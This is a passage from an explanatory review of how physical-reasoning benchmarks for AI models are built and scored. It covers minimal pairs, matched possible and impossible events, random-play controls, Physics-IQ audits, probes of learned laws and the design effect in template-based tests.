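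The hand-written agents provide some independent evidence that the groups aren't arbitrary, because their developers wrote rules without knowing the templates. Datalab and Eagle's Wing both have a rule about round objects, and they had the highest pass rates in the rolling scenario. Bambirds analyses the relative positions of blocks and pigs, and it did best at making objects fall on pigs and at clearing paths. At least for these scenarios, a single rule seems to help with several layouts.

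Grouping puzzles by strategy also has some basis in how people learn, although a machine might divide them up differently and still solve them. Allen, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Abstract strategy learning underlies flexible transfer in physical problem solving*, found that people who practised related puzzles learned strategies, such as catapulting or supporting an object, rather than a better general model of physics. They used a strategy on new puzzles only when the situation suited it, and could adjust it to the weights of objects they had never handled. Liu, Mao and colleagues, in *Flexible Physical Problem Solving with Strategy Acquisition and Composition*, report that people also learn abstract strategies in an extended version of the Virtual Tools game.

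Benchmark designers could test whether a scenario's templates share something people can learn. They do if practice on its training templates helps people with its test templates more than practice on other scenarios does. The human experiment on Phy-Q can't show this, because every participant played tasks from all 15 scenarios without a separate training stage.

A check that takes less work is to change which templates are held out. The relative height scenario has four templates, so there are six ways to train on two and test on the other two, and Xue and colleagues used one of them. An agent that passed some of these splits and failed others would probably have learned something narrower than a rule about height.

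## How can a test expose shortcuts when the training data are unknown?

Changing how tasks are split between training and testing only helps if researchers know what the model trained on, and with large pretrained models they usually don't. Developers rarely publish their training data in full, and the data may include much of the public internet. PHYRE's puzzles have been public since 2019, and Angry Birds is older, so nobody outside the developer can tell whether a given layout is new to the model.

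Researchers can build test items on which common shortcuts, such as going by how a scene looks, give wrong answers whatever the training data contained. They can also check how well a player does without the information that a task is supposed to require.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two nearly identical test items whose correct answers differ. *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 55,000 multiple-choice questions built from such pairs. The videos come from nine sources, including first-person recordings, robot data and tests of intuitive physics. Each video is paired with a very similar one that has the same question but the opposite answer, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both.

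This scoring rule lowers the expected score from guessing. With two possible answers, a guesser is right half the time on each item, but gets both right only ½ × ½ = 25% of the time. A model that overlooks the difference between the videos gives the same answer twice, so it always gets exactly one right. It therefore scores zero under pair scoring, compared with 50% if each item were scored separately.

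Let s be the share of pairs with both answers right and m the share with exactly one right. Ordinary accuracy is then

a = s + m/2,

which lies somewhere between s and (1 + s)/2. The best open model that Krojer and colleagues tested got 40.2% of pairs right, so its ordinary accuracy could have been as high as 70%. People got 92.9% of pairs right.

The model has to answer the two items separately. If it received both videos at once and could use the fact that the answers differed, guessing would give 50% again.

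Minimal pairs rule out any cue that the two items share, but they don't rule out memorised answers. A model whose training data included both videos and their answers could get the pair right without reasoning about physics. The videos may also differ in an unintended way, such as a change in lighting that correlates with the answer.

*TimeBlind* (2026) applies the method to timing. The two videos in each of its 600 pairs have the same static content and differ only in how events unfold. Of more than 20 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the best correctly distinguished the two videos in 48.2% of pairs, compared with 98.2% for people. The researchers conclude that even leading models rely heavily on static visual shortcuts. But a model that simply perceives motion poorly would fail in the same way.

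### Matched possible and impossible events

A different kind of test asks whether an event could happen at all. It borrows from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, arranged such events in sets of four videos. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not be blocked by a brick:

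| | Ball changes course | Ball rolls straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in the way | Possible | Impossible |
| No brick | Impossible | Possible |

The brick and the ball's path each appear equally often in possible and impossible videos, so neither gives the answer by itself. If a model scores the plausibility of the brick and the path separately and adds the scores, the two possible videos get the same total as the two impossible ones, because both pairs contain the same features. The model therefore can't score both possible videos above both impossible ones. It can only classify all four correctly if it relates the path to the brick.

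The benchmark has 1,416 videos, all involving objects that temporarily go out of view. They test whether a model expects objects to continue to exist, keep their shape, move continuously and not pass through one another. The answers for 344 of the videos are private, and models can be scored on them only through Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*. Unlike minimal pairs alone, this protects against memorised answers.

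Bordes and colleagues tested two kinds of model. Vision-language models judged one video at a time. Predictive models forecast the next part of a video, and their "surprise" score measured how far the forecast was from what followed. This score should be higher for the impossible video of a pair.

On the main set, where guessing gives 50%, the best model was V-JEPA 2, a predictive model, which scored 57.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.6%, and a majority vote of three people scored 96.4%. Each model's result was the best of about a dozen runs with different settings, so these scores somewhat overstate the models' accuracy. On the private videos, which each model attempted only once, V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4%, or 97 of 172 pairs. Guessing would give 86, plus or minus about 7, so this result is only weak evidence of any ability.

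The original IntPhys has simpler scenes and is largely solved. V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, scored 98.3% on it but only 53.8% on IntPhys 2. Its earlier success may have depended on the simple scenes. The drop could also reflect limited memory, because the IntPhys 2 videos hide objects for longer and these models process only a short stretch of video at a time. If the frames showing a ball before it was hidden fall outside that stretch, the model has no basis for predicting that the ball will reappear.

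Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, found a way to use matched videos with diffusion models that generate video from text. Because these models work by removing noise, the researchers add the same noise to a possible and an impossible video and measure how accurately the model estimates that noise in each. A smaller error roughly means that the model treats the video as more likely. If L(x) is the average error on video x, the model makes a mistake on a pair whenever

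L(possible) ≥ L(impossible).

The share of mistakes is the model's "plausibility preference error". Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect model 0%.

The test covers 12 scenarios, from colliding balls to moving shadows. Of 12 models, Hunyuan T2V had the lowest average error, at 43.6%, and AnimateDiff had the highest, at 60.8%. Although these averages are close to guessing, the results for individual scenarios show strong preferences in both directions. One version of Wan 2.1 averaged 43.8%, with errors of only 13.3% on a swinging pendulum but 64.0% on a flowing river. On waving cloth, six of the models preferred the impossible video more than 80% of the time.

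Guessing can't explain an 80% error rate. Yuan and colleagues suggest that impossible motion is sometimes visually easier to model than possible motion. If so, the videos in a pair differ in visual simplicity as well as physical possibility, and the error partly measures how visually simple they are. The link between noise error and likelihood is also approximate, because the error only bounds the likelihood.

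Still, the method measures something that people recognise as physics. Yuan and colleagues had people rate the physics of videos that the same models generated. The method's ranking of the models agreed moderately with the ranking from these ratings (a rank correlation of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement). Of three automatic judges, the best reached 0.39 and the worst showed no agreement with people. Larger models also tended to make fewer errors. But outsiders can't apply the test to closed models, because it requires the model's noise estimates.

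### Controls without the necessary information

Designers can test for shortcuts directly by withholding the information that a task is meant to require. A model given only the question can't use the video, one given a single frame can't use motion, and one given shuffled frames can't use the order of events. In a prediction task, the last frame before the cut shows where everything is but not how fast it is moving. If scores stay high under one of these conditions, high scores on the full test don't show that models use the missing information.

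The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes how researchers use such controls to reduce existing benchmarks to the questions that depend on the video. *Video-Index* (2026) does this in an audit of 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks, sampling up to 300 questions from each.

In *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals*, Osmanli, Cheng and Gong (2026) point out that a model can answer a question about pouring or sliding from patterns in the text and still fail to locate the event in the video. Their benchmark therefore includes questions about what happened, when and where, and repeats them with shuffled or masked frames.

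A high control score means the test is flawed, but it doesn't prove that a model with the full video used the shortcut. Some tasks should also need only a single frame, such as predicting whether a stack of blocks at rest will fall.

### Random moves as a control

In puzzles that require action, the natural control is a player that makes random moves. In *DeepPHY*, Xu and colleagues included this control when they tested 16 vision-language models on six physics games. On I-PHYRE, where the player removes blocks at chosen times, random play solved 62.5% of the puzzles within ten attempts. Only five of the 16 models did better, and the best, OpenAI's o3, solved 81.7%.

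First-attempt scores are more informative than totals after ten attempts, which depend on how much the moves vary as well as on physical reasoning. On the first attempt, random play solved 20.5% of the games and o3 solved 39.2%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the smallest model, solved 35.8%, more than some much larger models. After ten attempts it had reached only 38.3%, which suggests that it kept repeating much the same moves. Random play overtook it by trying something different each time.

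On PHYRE, o3 solved 23.1% of the tasks within ten attempts, and random play solved 7.6%. These scores depend on the simplified grid of positions and ball sizes, which allows only 125 moves and removes most of the solutions. Random play solved 1.1% of the tasks on its first attempt, so on average only one or two of the 125 moves solve a given task.

Those moves also seem to be unevenly spread across tasks. If every task had the same share of working moves, ten random attempts would have solved about 11% of the tasks, not 7.6%. Some tasks may have no solution on the grid at all, so even a player with perfect knowledge of physics might score well below 100%. Trying all 125 moves on every task would show the highest possible score.

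The wording of the prompt also affects scores. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 2.4% of the PHYRE tasks, far below random play, when it had to name a move directly, and 12.9% when it also had to predict the move's result. Its knowledge of physics was presumably the same both times. For most models, though, asking for a prediction slightly lowered the score.

The billiards game in *DeepPHY* gave the most misleading result. GPT-4o-mini scored 100%, while random play scored 48% and o3 only 26%. Xu and colleagues found that the models kept hitting the ball at full power along the most direct path to a pocket and rarely used spin. The starting layout was always the same, so once GPT-4o-mini happened on a sequence that worked, it could repeat that sequence every time.

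### Realistic video and correct physics

Generated video can look convincing and still be physically wrong. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, tested for this with the Physics-IQ benchmark. They filmed 66 experiments with solids, fluids, light, heat and magnets, each from three angles and in two takes. Many are deliberately unusual, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. A model may have trained on many videos of falling dominoes, but if it copied them, it would show the whole row falling, even though the duck should stop the fall halfway.

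The model receives either the first three seconds or just the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a text description, and generates the next five seconds. The researchers compare the result with the real recording. Three of their four measures are based on where pixels change. If R is the set of moving pixels in the real video and G the set in the generated one, the basic measure is

overlap = |R ∩ G| / |R ∪ G|.

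The other two also account for when the motion happens and how much there is. The fourth compares pixel values directly. Two real takes of the same experiment overlap by only 68%, so Motamed and colleagues scale the total to give a second real take a score of 100.

The best of eight models, a version of Google's VideoPoet that received several frames, scored 29.5. The version that received only the last frame serves as a control. It scored 20.3, so about two thirds of the best score didn't depend on seeing motion.

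OpenAI's Sora had the lowest score, 10.0, although its videos looked the most real. When another AI model was shown a real video and a generated one and had to pick out the generated one, it was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, compared with 74.8% for the next most realistic model. Given a burning match being lowered into water, Runway Gen 3 generated a video in which each frame looked excellent but the events were physically impossible, because a candle appeared from nowhere and caught fire.

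Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics scores. With only eight models, this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, but Sora's result shows that a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Sora's physics score needs some caution, because the model often cut to a new shot despite instructions to keep the camera still, which the pixel measures penalise heavily. The researchers expected the score to rise substantially if Sora followed the instruction.

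### What Physics-IQ Verified corrected

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the Physics-IQ benchmark in *Physics-IQ Verified*, with two of the original researchers as advisers. Of the 198 videos used for scoring, 69 had unclear text prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the physics being tested. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck but did not indicate the ball's speed. A generated video in which the ball stopped before reaching the duck was therefore consistent with the prompt but did not match the recording. The new prompt says that the ball hits the duck, which makes the task fairer but gives away part of the outcome.

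They also rewrote all the prompts to suit each model, removed the irrelevant movement and changed the scoring so that every video counts equally. These corrections reversed the order of four of the 15 pairs among the six newer models they tested, and Wan 2.2 dropped from first to third. Its earlier lead had come partly from the irrelevant movement.

The table gives scores on the corrected benchmark, averaged over four runs.

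| Model (Rädsch and colleagues) | Original prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos 3 | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 15.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 23.8 | 25.3 |

Sora 2 gained almost 11 points, largely because the new prompts reduced unwanted camera movement. This supports the suspicion that camera movement was partly responsible for the original Sora's low score.

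The researchers also found that Sora 2 had changed. In October 2025, soon after its release, it scored 40.6 with the original prompts, higher than any result in the table. It scored 16.0 in December and 15.7 in April 2026. The October score comes from a single run, but repeated runs usually differ by only a point or two. When a model runs on a company's servers, outsiders can't be sure they are testing the same system from one month to the next.

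Physics-IQ Verified still compares each video with one real recording. A generated video that shows a different but physically possible outcome loses points.

### How well do the newest models do?

Ferrara's *DominoBench*, from November 2026, has the most recent results. It combines minimal pairs with chain reactions in still pictures. In one pair, a small ball drops into the bucket of a seesaw with spikes above a person. If the counterweight is 1.25 grid squares wide, the ball outweighs it and the spikes come down. If it is 1.5 squares wide, the seesaw doesn't tip. *DominoBench* has 427 such pairs, and in each a small change in one quantity decides whether one person survives.

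The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four models on the full benchmark. The "deciding person" is the one whose fate differs between the two pictures. In the last column, the models also received the calculation that determines this person's fate, including the necessary quantities but not the answer.

| Model (Ferrara) | Every person's fate | Both pictures of a pair | Deciding person | Deciding person, with calculation |
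|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 62 | 40 | 75 | 81 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 60 | 39 | 75 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 16 | 61 | 85 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 42 | 13 | 59 | 88 |
| Always "everyone survives" | 25 | 0 | 50 | – |

The first column is misleading on its own, because most of Claude Opus 5.5's lead over the baseline comes from people whose fate is the same in both pictures. The model gets every fate right in 47% of the pictures, compared with 25% for always answering that everyone survives. On the deciding person, it does only moderately better than a coin toss. Opus 5.5 and the three other Claude models that completed the full benchmark gave identical answers to both pictures in 50% to 69% of pairs.

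On a smaller set of 62 pairs, the best Gemini 4 model and the two GPT-6 models each got both pictures right in 34% of pairs, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 24%.

Ferrara also investigated why the models fail. Replacing the picture with exact coordinates in text raised the accuracy of three Claude models on the deciding person by at most six points, so misreading the picture was not the main problem. Pointing out the deciding step helped one of the three considerably and the others little, while supplying the calculation helped all three a lot. These models can evidently use the right quantity but seldom work it out unaided. This explanation fits the GPT-6 models less well, because they did better without help and gained much less from the calculation.

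These scores probably understate the models' knowledge of physics. Every pair lies close to a tipping point, so a model can get the physics of a seesaw right and still fail because its estimate is slightly off. A still picture can't show how fast a ball will be moving when it arrives, so the model has to work that out over several steps. The Claude models had no tools for simulating the scene. Ferrara did not test people, many of whom might find it hard to judge whether a ball outweighs a counterweight that is a quarter of a square wider.

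For a comparison with people, Ferrara cites Physion, a video benchmark that Bear and colleagues published in 2021. It covers eight kinds of event, in which objects topple like dominoes, support one another, collide, contain one another, drop, hang together in chains, roll or drape over each other like cloth. Each video stops partway, and the viewer predicts whether two marked objects will touch. People did much better than models working from video. Models given the objects' exact states came considerably closer to human performance, which suggests that perception was a large part of the difficulty in Physion, whereas exact coordinates hardly helped in *DominoBench*.

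Of these tests, only the original IntPhys is clearly close to solved. The high scores on I-PHYRE and billiards are weak evidence of physical reasoning, because random play or one repeated sequence of shots also scores well. Even the models of late 2026 fail most pairs in *DominoBench*. The low scores on Krojer and colleagues' video pairs, IntPhys 2 and *LikePhys* come from models of 2025 or earlier, so we can infer little from them about the newest models.

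## How can one tell which physical laws a model has learned?

A model's average error measures how accurate its predictions are, but doesn't identify the law they follow. A crude rule can predict most physical motion fairly well, and the situations that would distinguish one law from another add little to the average. For example, planets move only a short way between observations. In orbits that Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated for *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, repeating a planet's last position gives a squared error about 650 times smaller than always guessing the average position of its orbit. This rule therefore explains 99.8% of the variance in position without using any physical law.

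Even perfect predictions sometimes can't identify the law. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give the example of an object circling a fixed centre at distance 1 and speed 1. Its inward acceleration at distance r is 1/r² under an inverse-square law and r under a spring-like law. Both equal 1 at distance 1, so both laws produce the same circle with the same timing, and no recording of that orbit can show which law is at work.

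If the object is instead released from rest at distance 2, its acceleration is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. After 0.4 units of time, its distance is about 1.98 under the first law and 1.84 under the second. With a typical measurement error of 0.1, judging from one release would still identify the wrong law about a quarter of the time, but using the average of ten releases would do so only about 1.5% of the time. Repeating the measurement would not help on the circular orbit.

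### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a star. The model received only positions and learned to predict the next one. On new solar systems, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the last position, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

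Kepler could also predict orbits very well by treating them as ellipses, but Newton's laws explained the ellipses and applied to many other problems. To find out whether their model had learned anything like Newton's laws, Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe, which tests how a model extrapolates when it learns a new task from a few examples. A few examples always fit many rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency towards some of these rules over others. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should tend towards rules based on Newton's variables (masses, relative positions and relative velocities).

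The probe is simplest when there are only finitely many states, as in a board game. Let φ(x) be the board that results from a sequence of moves x. The researchers give every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on a few labelled sequences. They then record its predictions m(x) for other sequences, and repeat all this with new labels. Two measures summarise the predictions:

- how often m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′), meaning that two sequences lead to the same board
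- how often m(x) ≠ m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′), meaning that they lead to different boards.

Both are needed, because a model that always gives the same answer does perfectly on the first and fails completely on the second.

To test the orbit model, the researchers made 100 small datasets in which each label was a simple function of the Newtonian state. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each dataset and compared its predictions with those of a simple model that received the state directly. The orbit model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

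They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as training data. The predicted forces were poor. On a larger set of simulated systems, they used a program to search for a formula that fit the predictions. The correct formula is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and three of the formulas did not include distance. When an oracle with access to the true state made the predictions, the same search found the correct law every time.

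Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model relies on separate rules of thumb rather than one law. The five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a search for formulas will return an odd one whenever no simple formula fits the predictions. The formulas show that the model's force predictions don't follow Newton's law, but they don't show that the model applies five laws of its own.

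### What a poor result on the probe means

A model can also do poorly on the probe and still have learned something useful about the state. Vafa and colleagues ran the probe on models trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. The trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike, about the same as an untrained transformer (0.71), and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards, worse than the untrained one (0.84). But when both learned to tell which colour had more tiles on the board, the trained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy and the untrained one 75.4%. The trained transformer had evidently already learned a lot about the board that the probe did not detect.

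Part of the explanation may be that the Othello models grouped together boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction often had some wrong tiles but still allowed the same legal moves as the true board. The model was originally trained only to predict the next move, so that training did little to make it distinguish these boards.

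The same caution applies to a small experiment with language models. The researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other times were poor. All three can state Newton's law of gravitation when asked, so the result shows that they failed to recognise where it applied, not that they didn't know it.

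### Replies to the orbit study

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbit model's failure to the way it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word, so the model started training with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had recovered the order of the bins only roughly, which would make it hard to calculate distances and therefore forces.

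They then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, with some noise added to make long predictions more stable. This alone did not produce a Newtonian model. The decisive change was to limit how many past positions the model could use. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ current position + last change in position + acceleration × Δt².

Two past positions are therefore enough for Newton's method, provided the model can work out the acceleration. To see what the models computed, the researchers used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. In a model limited to two positions, the probes predicted the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). In a model with 100 positions, they predicted the force less accurately (about 0.9) but the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (about 0.998).

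The model with the longer history, which Liu and colleagues call Keplerian, also predicted orbits more accurately. Choosing the model with the lower prediction error would therefore have favoured the less Newtonian one. The researchers speculate that a Newtonian model would perform better in situations unlike its training data. Their setting was simpler than the original because every planet orbited the same fixed star.

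*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) kept the bins and added physics to the training. In one version, the model also had to predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, this reduced the mean squared error in position from 0.86 to 0.14. Other versions used positions relative to the star. Among these, the one with the most accurate forecasts had less than a third of the position error of its plain counterpart (0.063 against 0.203), but it conserved angular momentum less well (a drift of 0.61 against 0.45).

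On a version of the force task, the best of nine models raised the average agreement between predicted and true directions from 0.34 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect. Predictions that were all 57 degrees off would score about 0.54, so the model improved but its predictions are still far from Newton's law. The result comes from a single training run.

### Three tests with a swinging lamp

Pretrained video models did much better in a later test. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) adapted six of them to show how a lamp hanging from a ceiling moves during an earthquake. The models trained on 5,206 simulated videos and were rewarded only for matching the videos, with no term for obeying physics. Each model receives a first frame, the ceiling's movement and two lengths describing the lamp, then generates 12 seconds of video, two seconds at a time. Before adaptation,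 none of the models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

The lamp is a pendulum with a moving support. If θ is its angle from the vertical, u the sideways position of the ceiling, L the pendulum's effective length and g the acceleration due to gravity, then

θ″ + 2ζωθ′ + ω² sin θ = −(u″/L) cos θ, with ω² = g/L.

The primes stand for rates of change over time, and ζ is a small amount of damping. Li and colleagues split this motion into three parts and tested each separately.

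For small swings, sin θ is almost equal to θ, and the equation becomes linear. The lamp follows slow shaking, swings widely when the shaking matches its natural frequency (resonance), and hardly moves when the shaking is much faster.

Because the rod is rigid, the lamp moves in an arc and has to rise as it swings out, although the input doesn't specify this rise. If D is the lamp's distance from the pivot and x its sideways displacement, it rises by D − √(D² − x²), or roughly x²/2D.

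**The lengthening period.** At larger angles, sin θ is noticeably smaller than θ, so the force pulling the lamp back is weaker than the linear equation predicts. If T₀ is the period of very small swings and θ₀ the largest angle in radians, the period is

T ≈ T₀(1 + θ₀²/16 + …).

A swing of 60 degrees takes 7.1% longer than one of 10 degrees. In a linear pendulum, both would take the same time.

| Test (Li and colleagues) | Size of the effect in training, relative to the swing's squared displacement | Models that passed |
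|---|---|---|
| Resonance | the swing itself | 6 of 6 |
| Arc | 5.8% | 5 of 6 |
| Lengthening period, after two seconds of motion | 0.74% | 5 of 6 |
| Lengthening period, from a single frame | 0.74% | 1 of 6 |

A model that ignored that larger swings take longer would miss less than 1% of the swing's squared displacement over a typical two-second stretch of training video, which would barely change an average error. Li and colleagues therefore tested the effect directly by turning off the earthquake and releasing the lamp from different angles. In five models, larger swings did take longer, even though only about 1% of the training clips contained swings beyond 45 degrees.

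The standard was fairly lenient: a model passed if its typical result was closer to the true value than to the value for a linear pendulum. The five models' median results ranged from 60% to 132% of the correct lengthening, so some had learned the effect only approximately.

There is good evidence that the models did more than replay training videos. When the researchers halved, replaced or stopped the shaking halfway through a video, the best model, Wan, followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 cases. Wan also produced roughly the right period for lamps shorter or longer than any in training, whereas Kang and colleagues' video models tended to copy the nearest training case. When a scene contained two or three objects, each swung at its own period, although every training video showed only one object.

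Pretraining mattered for this wider success. Li and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on the same videos. These had only about half of Wan's error on validation cases, so they would have looked better than Wan if judged by average error. After seeing two seconds of motion, they too made larger swings take longer. But when they started from a single frame at 45 or 60 degrees, the lamp lost its shape, and in scenes with three objects they merged everything into one object in the middle. The models could evidently learn the lengthening period from the lamp videos alone, but not how to handle unfamiliar poses and scenes.

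### When a score understates what a model knows

Four of the five models that passed the last test when given two seconds of motion failed it when given a single frame. HunyuanVideo had the second-lowest overall error of the six models, but when the researchers gave it a picture of the lamp at 60 degrees, the lamp stayed there as if there were no gravity. When they gave it two seconds of real swinging that ended in the same pose, the lamp swung normally, and its period lengthened with the size of the swing.

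The law is the same in both cases, but a single frame doesn't show velocity. The model has to infer that the lamp is at rest in a pose that none of its training videos started from. All six models produced a swing in at least 78 of 80 releases from 10 or 20 degrees, which are closer to the usual starting pose.

The models might have copied the right period from the two seconds of video. To check this, Li and colleagues replaced the clip with one of a linear pendulum that ended in the same frame. The lengthening decreased only slightly, so the models had not simply copied it from the original clip.

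When a benchmark starts from one picture, as one version of Physics-IQ does, a low score may reflect a failure to infer the starting state rather than a failure to learn the physics. Errors can also build up as a model continues its own video. When Li and colleagues replaced the last two seconds of each model's output with the true motion before the model continued, its sideways error over the next two seconds typically fell by 61% to 76%.

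The size of a model's error doesn't always show whether it has learned a physical law. In a version of Wan trained on three physical systems, removing some small added components made the error for the lamp 4.5 times as large, mostly because the model misjudged the lamp's length, but it still passed all three tests. For a block that rocks and hits the floor, supplying the true recent motion lowered the error by about a fifth, but the block still lost less than half as much speed on impact as it should have.

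### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers can also look for physical knowledge that never reaches a model's output. Esmati, Nath and colleagues did this with three video diffusion models in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026). They ran each model's noise-removing process approximately backwards, turning existing videos of possible and impossible events into noise. They recorded the model's internal activity during this process and trained linear probes on these recordings to classify each video as possible or impossible.

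The probes were right 81.3% of the time for the best model, a small version of Wan, averaged over the IntPhys and InfLevel benchmarks. Probes on the compressed video that the model receives as input did no better than guessing, so the model's own processing had made the difference detectable.

Esmati and colleagues describe this as knowledge that the models have even when their generated videos break physical laws. But they rely on other studies for evidence of those violations and did not score the physics of these models' own videos. Their experiment also tests recognition, since the models processed finished videos instead of generating what happens next. The probes were trained and tested on videos from the same benchmark, so they may have learned patterns specific to it. Accuracy was only about 55% to 68% on the more realistic IntPhys 2.

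Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. An orbiting body's position and velocity determine both the force on it and the ellipse it follows, so researchers may be able to decode the force or the ellipse from a network that tracks position and velocity, even if the network doesn't use them in its predictions. Esmati and colleagues found a related mismatch in the video model Wan when they added noise to one part of the network at a time. Probes worked best on a fairly late layer, but adding noise to the early layers reduced the plausibility of the generated video the most.

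To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes accordingly. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) first showed that linear probes could read speed, momentum and gravity from three large video models. Some probes still worked when the scene changed, such as when a can replaced the ball. The researchers then added the pattern that a probe had associated with rolling direction to a model's internal activity, and this could make the object in the generated video roll the other way. This is evidence that the model uses the pattern for direction, but it doesn't show that the model uses the gravity or momentum values that the probes could read.

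Liu and Chen (2026), in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, instead suppressed such patterns in small models that predict the motion of objects. Suppressing the pattern associated with contact made predictions worse around collisions. The results for hidden objects were less clear, because suppressing unrelated patterns sometimes had a similar effect. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes a more systematic method to find out how a transformer predicts an oscillator. The method combines two tests for correlation with a weak and a strong test of cause.

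### What would justify saying that a model has learned a law?

Li and colleagues say a model has learned a law when its output obeys that law in unseen cases, whatever happens inside the model. Changing the shaking or the release angle is the right test for that claim. Vafa and colleagues also expect a model that has learned mechanics to use it for new tasks, such as predicting forces. A model could meet the first standard and fail the second, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The first standard is enough for an engineer who wants videos of swinging lamps, but a scientist who hopes to get a new law out of a model needs something closer to the second.

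If a model adapts successfully to a new task and a model without the original training does worse, that is good evidence that the first model can reuse what it learned. Failure is harder to interpret, because the fine-tuning or the way the task is presented may be the cause. Reading internal states is most useful when the output is wrong, since it can help show whether the model lacked the information or failed to use it. It can't show by itself that the model would behave correctly in a new situation.

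Researchers using any of these methods have to decide in advance which laws to compare. Yuan and Liu prove that, under fairly general conditions, experiments can identify a law to any desired accuracy only if every two candidate laws give different results in at least one experiment. The lengthening-period test distinguishes a real pendulum from a linear one, but a lamp whose period lengthened three times as much as it should would also pass.

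## How can coverage and the uncertainty it causes be measured?

A test that uses few situations supports only a narrow claim, even if it compares the right candidate laws. PHYRE's cross-template test has 500 tasks, but they come from only five templates. Tasks from one template share a layout and a general strategy, so a program that solves one is more likely to solve the others. The 500 results therefore provide less information than results from 500 unrelated puzzles would.

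### The design effect

Suppose a test has n tasks, m from each template. Each result is 1 if the program solves the task and 0 if it doesn't, and v is the variance of a single result. Let r be the correlation between results on two tasks from the same template. An r of 0 means the tasks behave like unrelated puzzles, and an r of 1 means the program solves either all of a template's tasks or none.

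With unrelated tasks, the variance of the average score is v/n. With related tasks, each result also varies together with the m − 1 others from its template, and each of those adds a covariance of rv. The variance of the average becomes

(v/n) × (1 + (m − 1)r).

Statisticians call the factor 1 + (m − 1)r the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective number of tasks, which is the number of unrelated tasks that would give an equally precise score.

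Bakhtin and colleagues report that the original one-ball DQN solved 34.5% of tasks from new templates within ten attempts, with a standard deviation of 10.2 points over the ten official splits. If the 500 tasks in each split were unrelated, the expected standard deviation would be √(0.345 × 0.655 / 500), or about 2.1 points. The actual variance is about 23 times larger, a ratio called the design effect. With 100 tasks per template, 1 + 99r = 23, so r, the correlation between results on tasks from the same template, is about 0.22. The 500 tasks therefore give about as much information as 22 unrelated tasks.

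A correlation of 0.22 is fairly modest, but it has a large effect because 100 tasks share it. The estimate is rough because it comes from only ten splits. Even if the splits were independent, a 95% range for the design effect would be about 11 to 77, giving an effective number of tasks between about 7 and 45.

Part of the 10.2 points comes from training, because each split has its own training templates and therefore its own network. The random agent, which does no training, solved 6.8% of the tasks from new templates, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points. If the tasks were independent, the standard deviation would be 1.1 points, so the design effect is about 20. Differences in difficulty between templates can evidently produce a large design effect without retraining.

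On familiar templates, the DQN solved 81.4% of the tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points across the ten splits, close to the 1.7 expected for unrelated tasks. Every within-template split contains 20 tasks from each of the same 25 templates, so an easy template raises the score in all ten splits equally and doesn't add to the differences between them. The small standard deviation is therefore not evidence that tasks from one template are unrelated.

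### More tasks or more templates?

Generating more tasks from the same templates hardly reduces the uncertainty about new templates. The table gives the expected standard deviation of a score like the DQN's if r stays at 0.22.

| Test templates | Tasks per template | Total tasks | Expected standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 10.2 |
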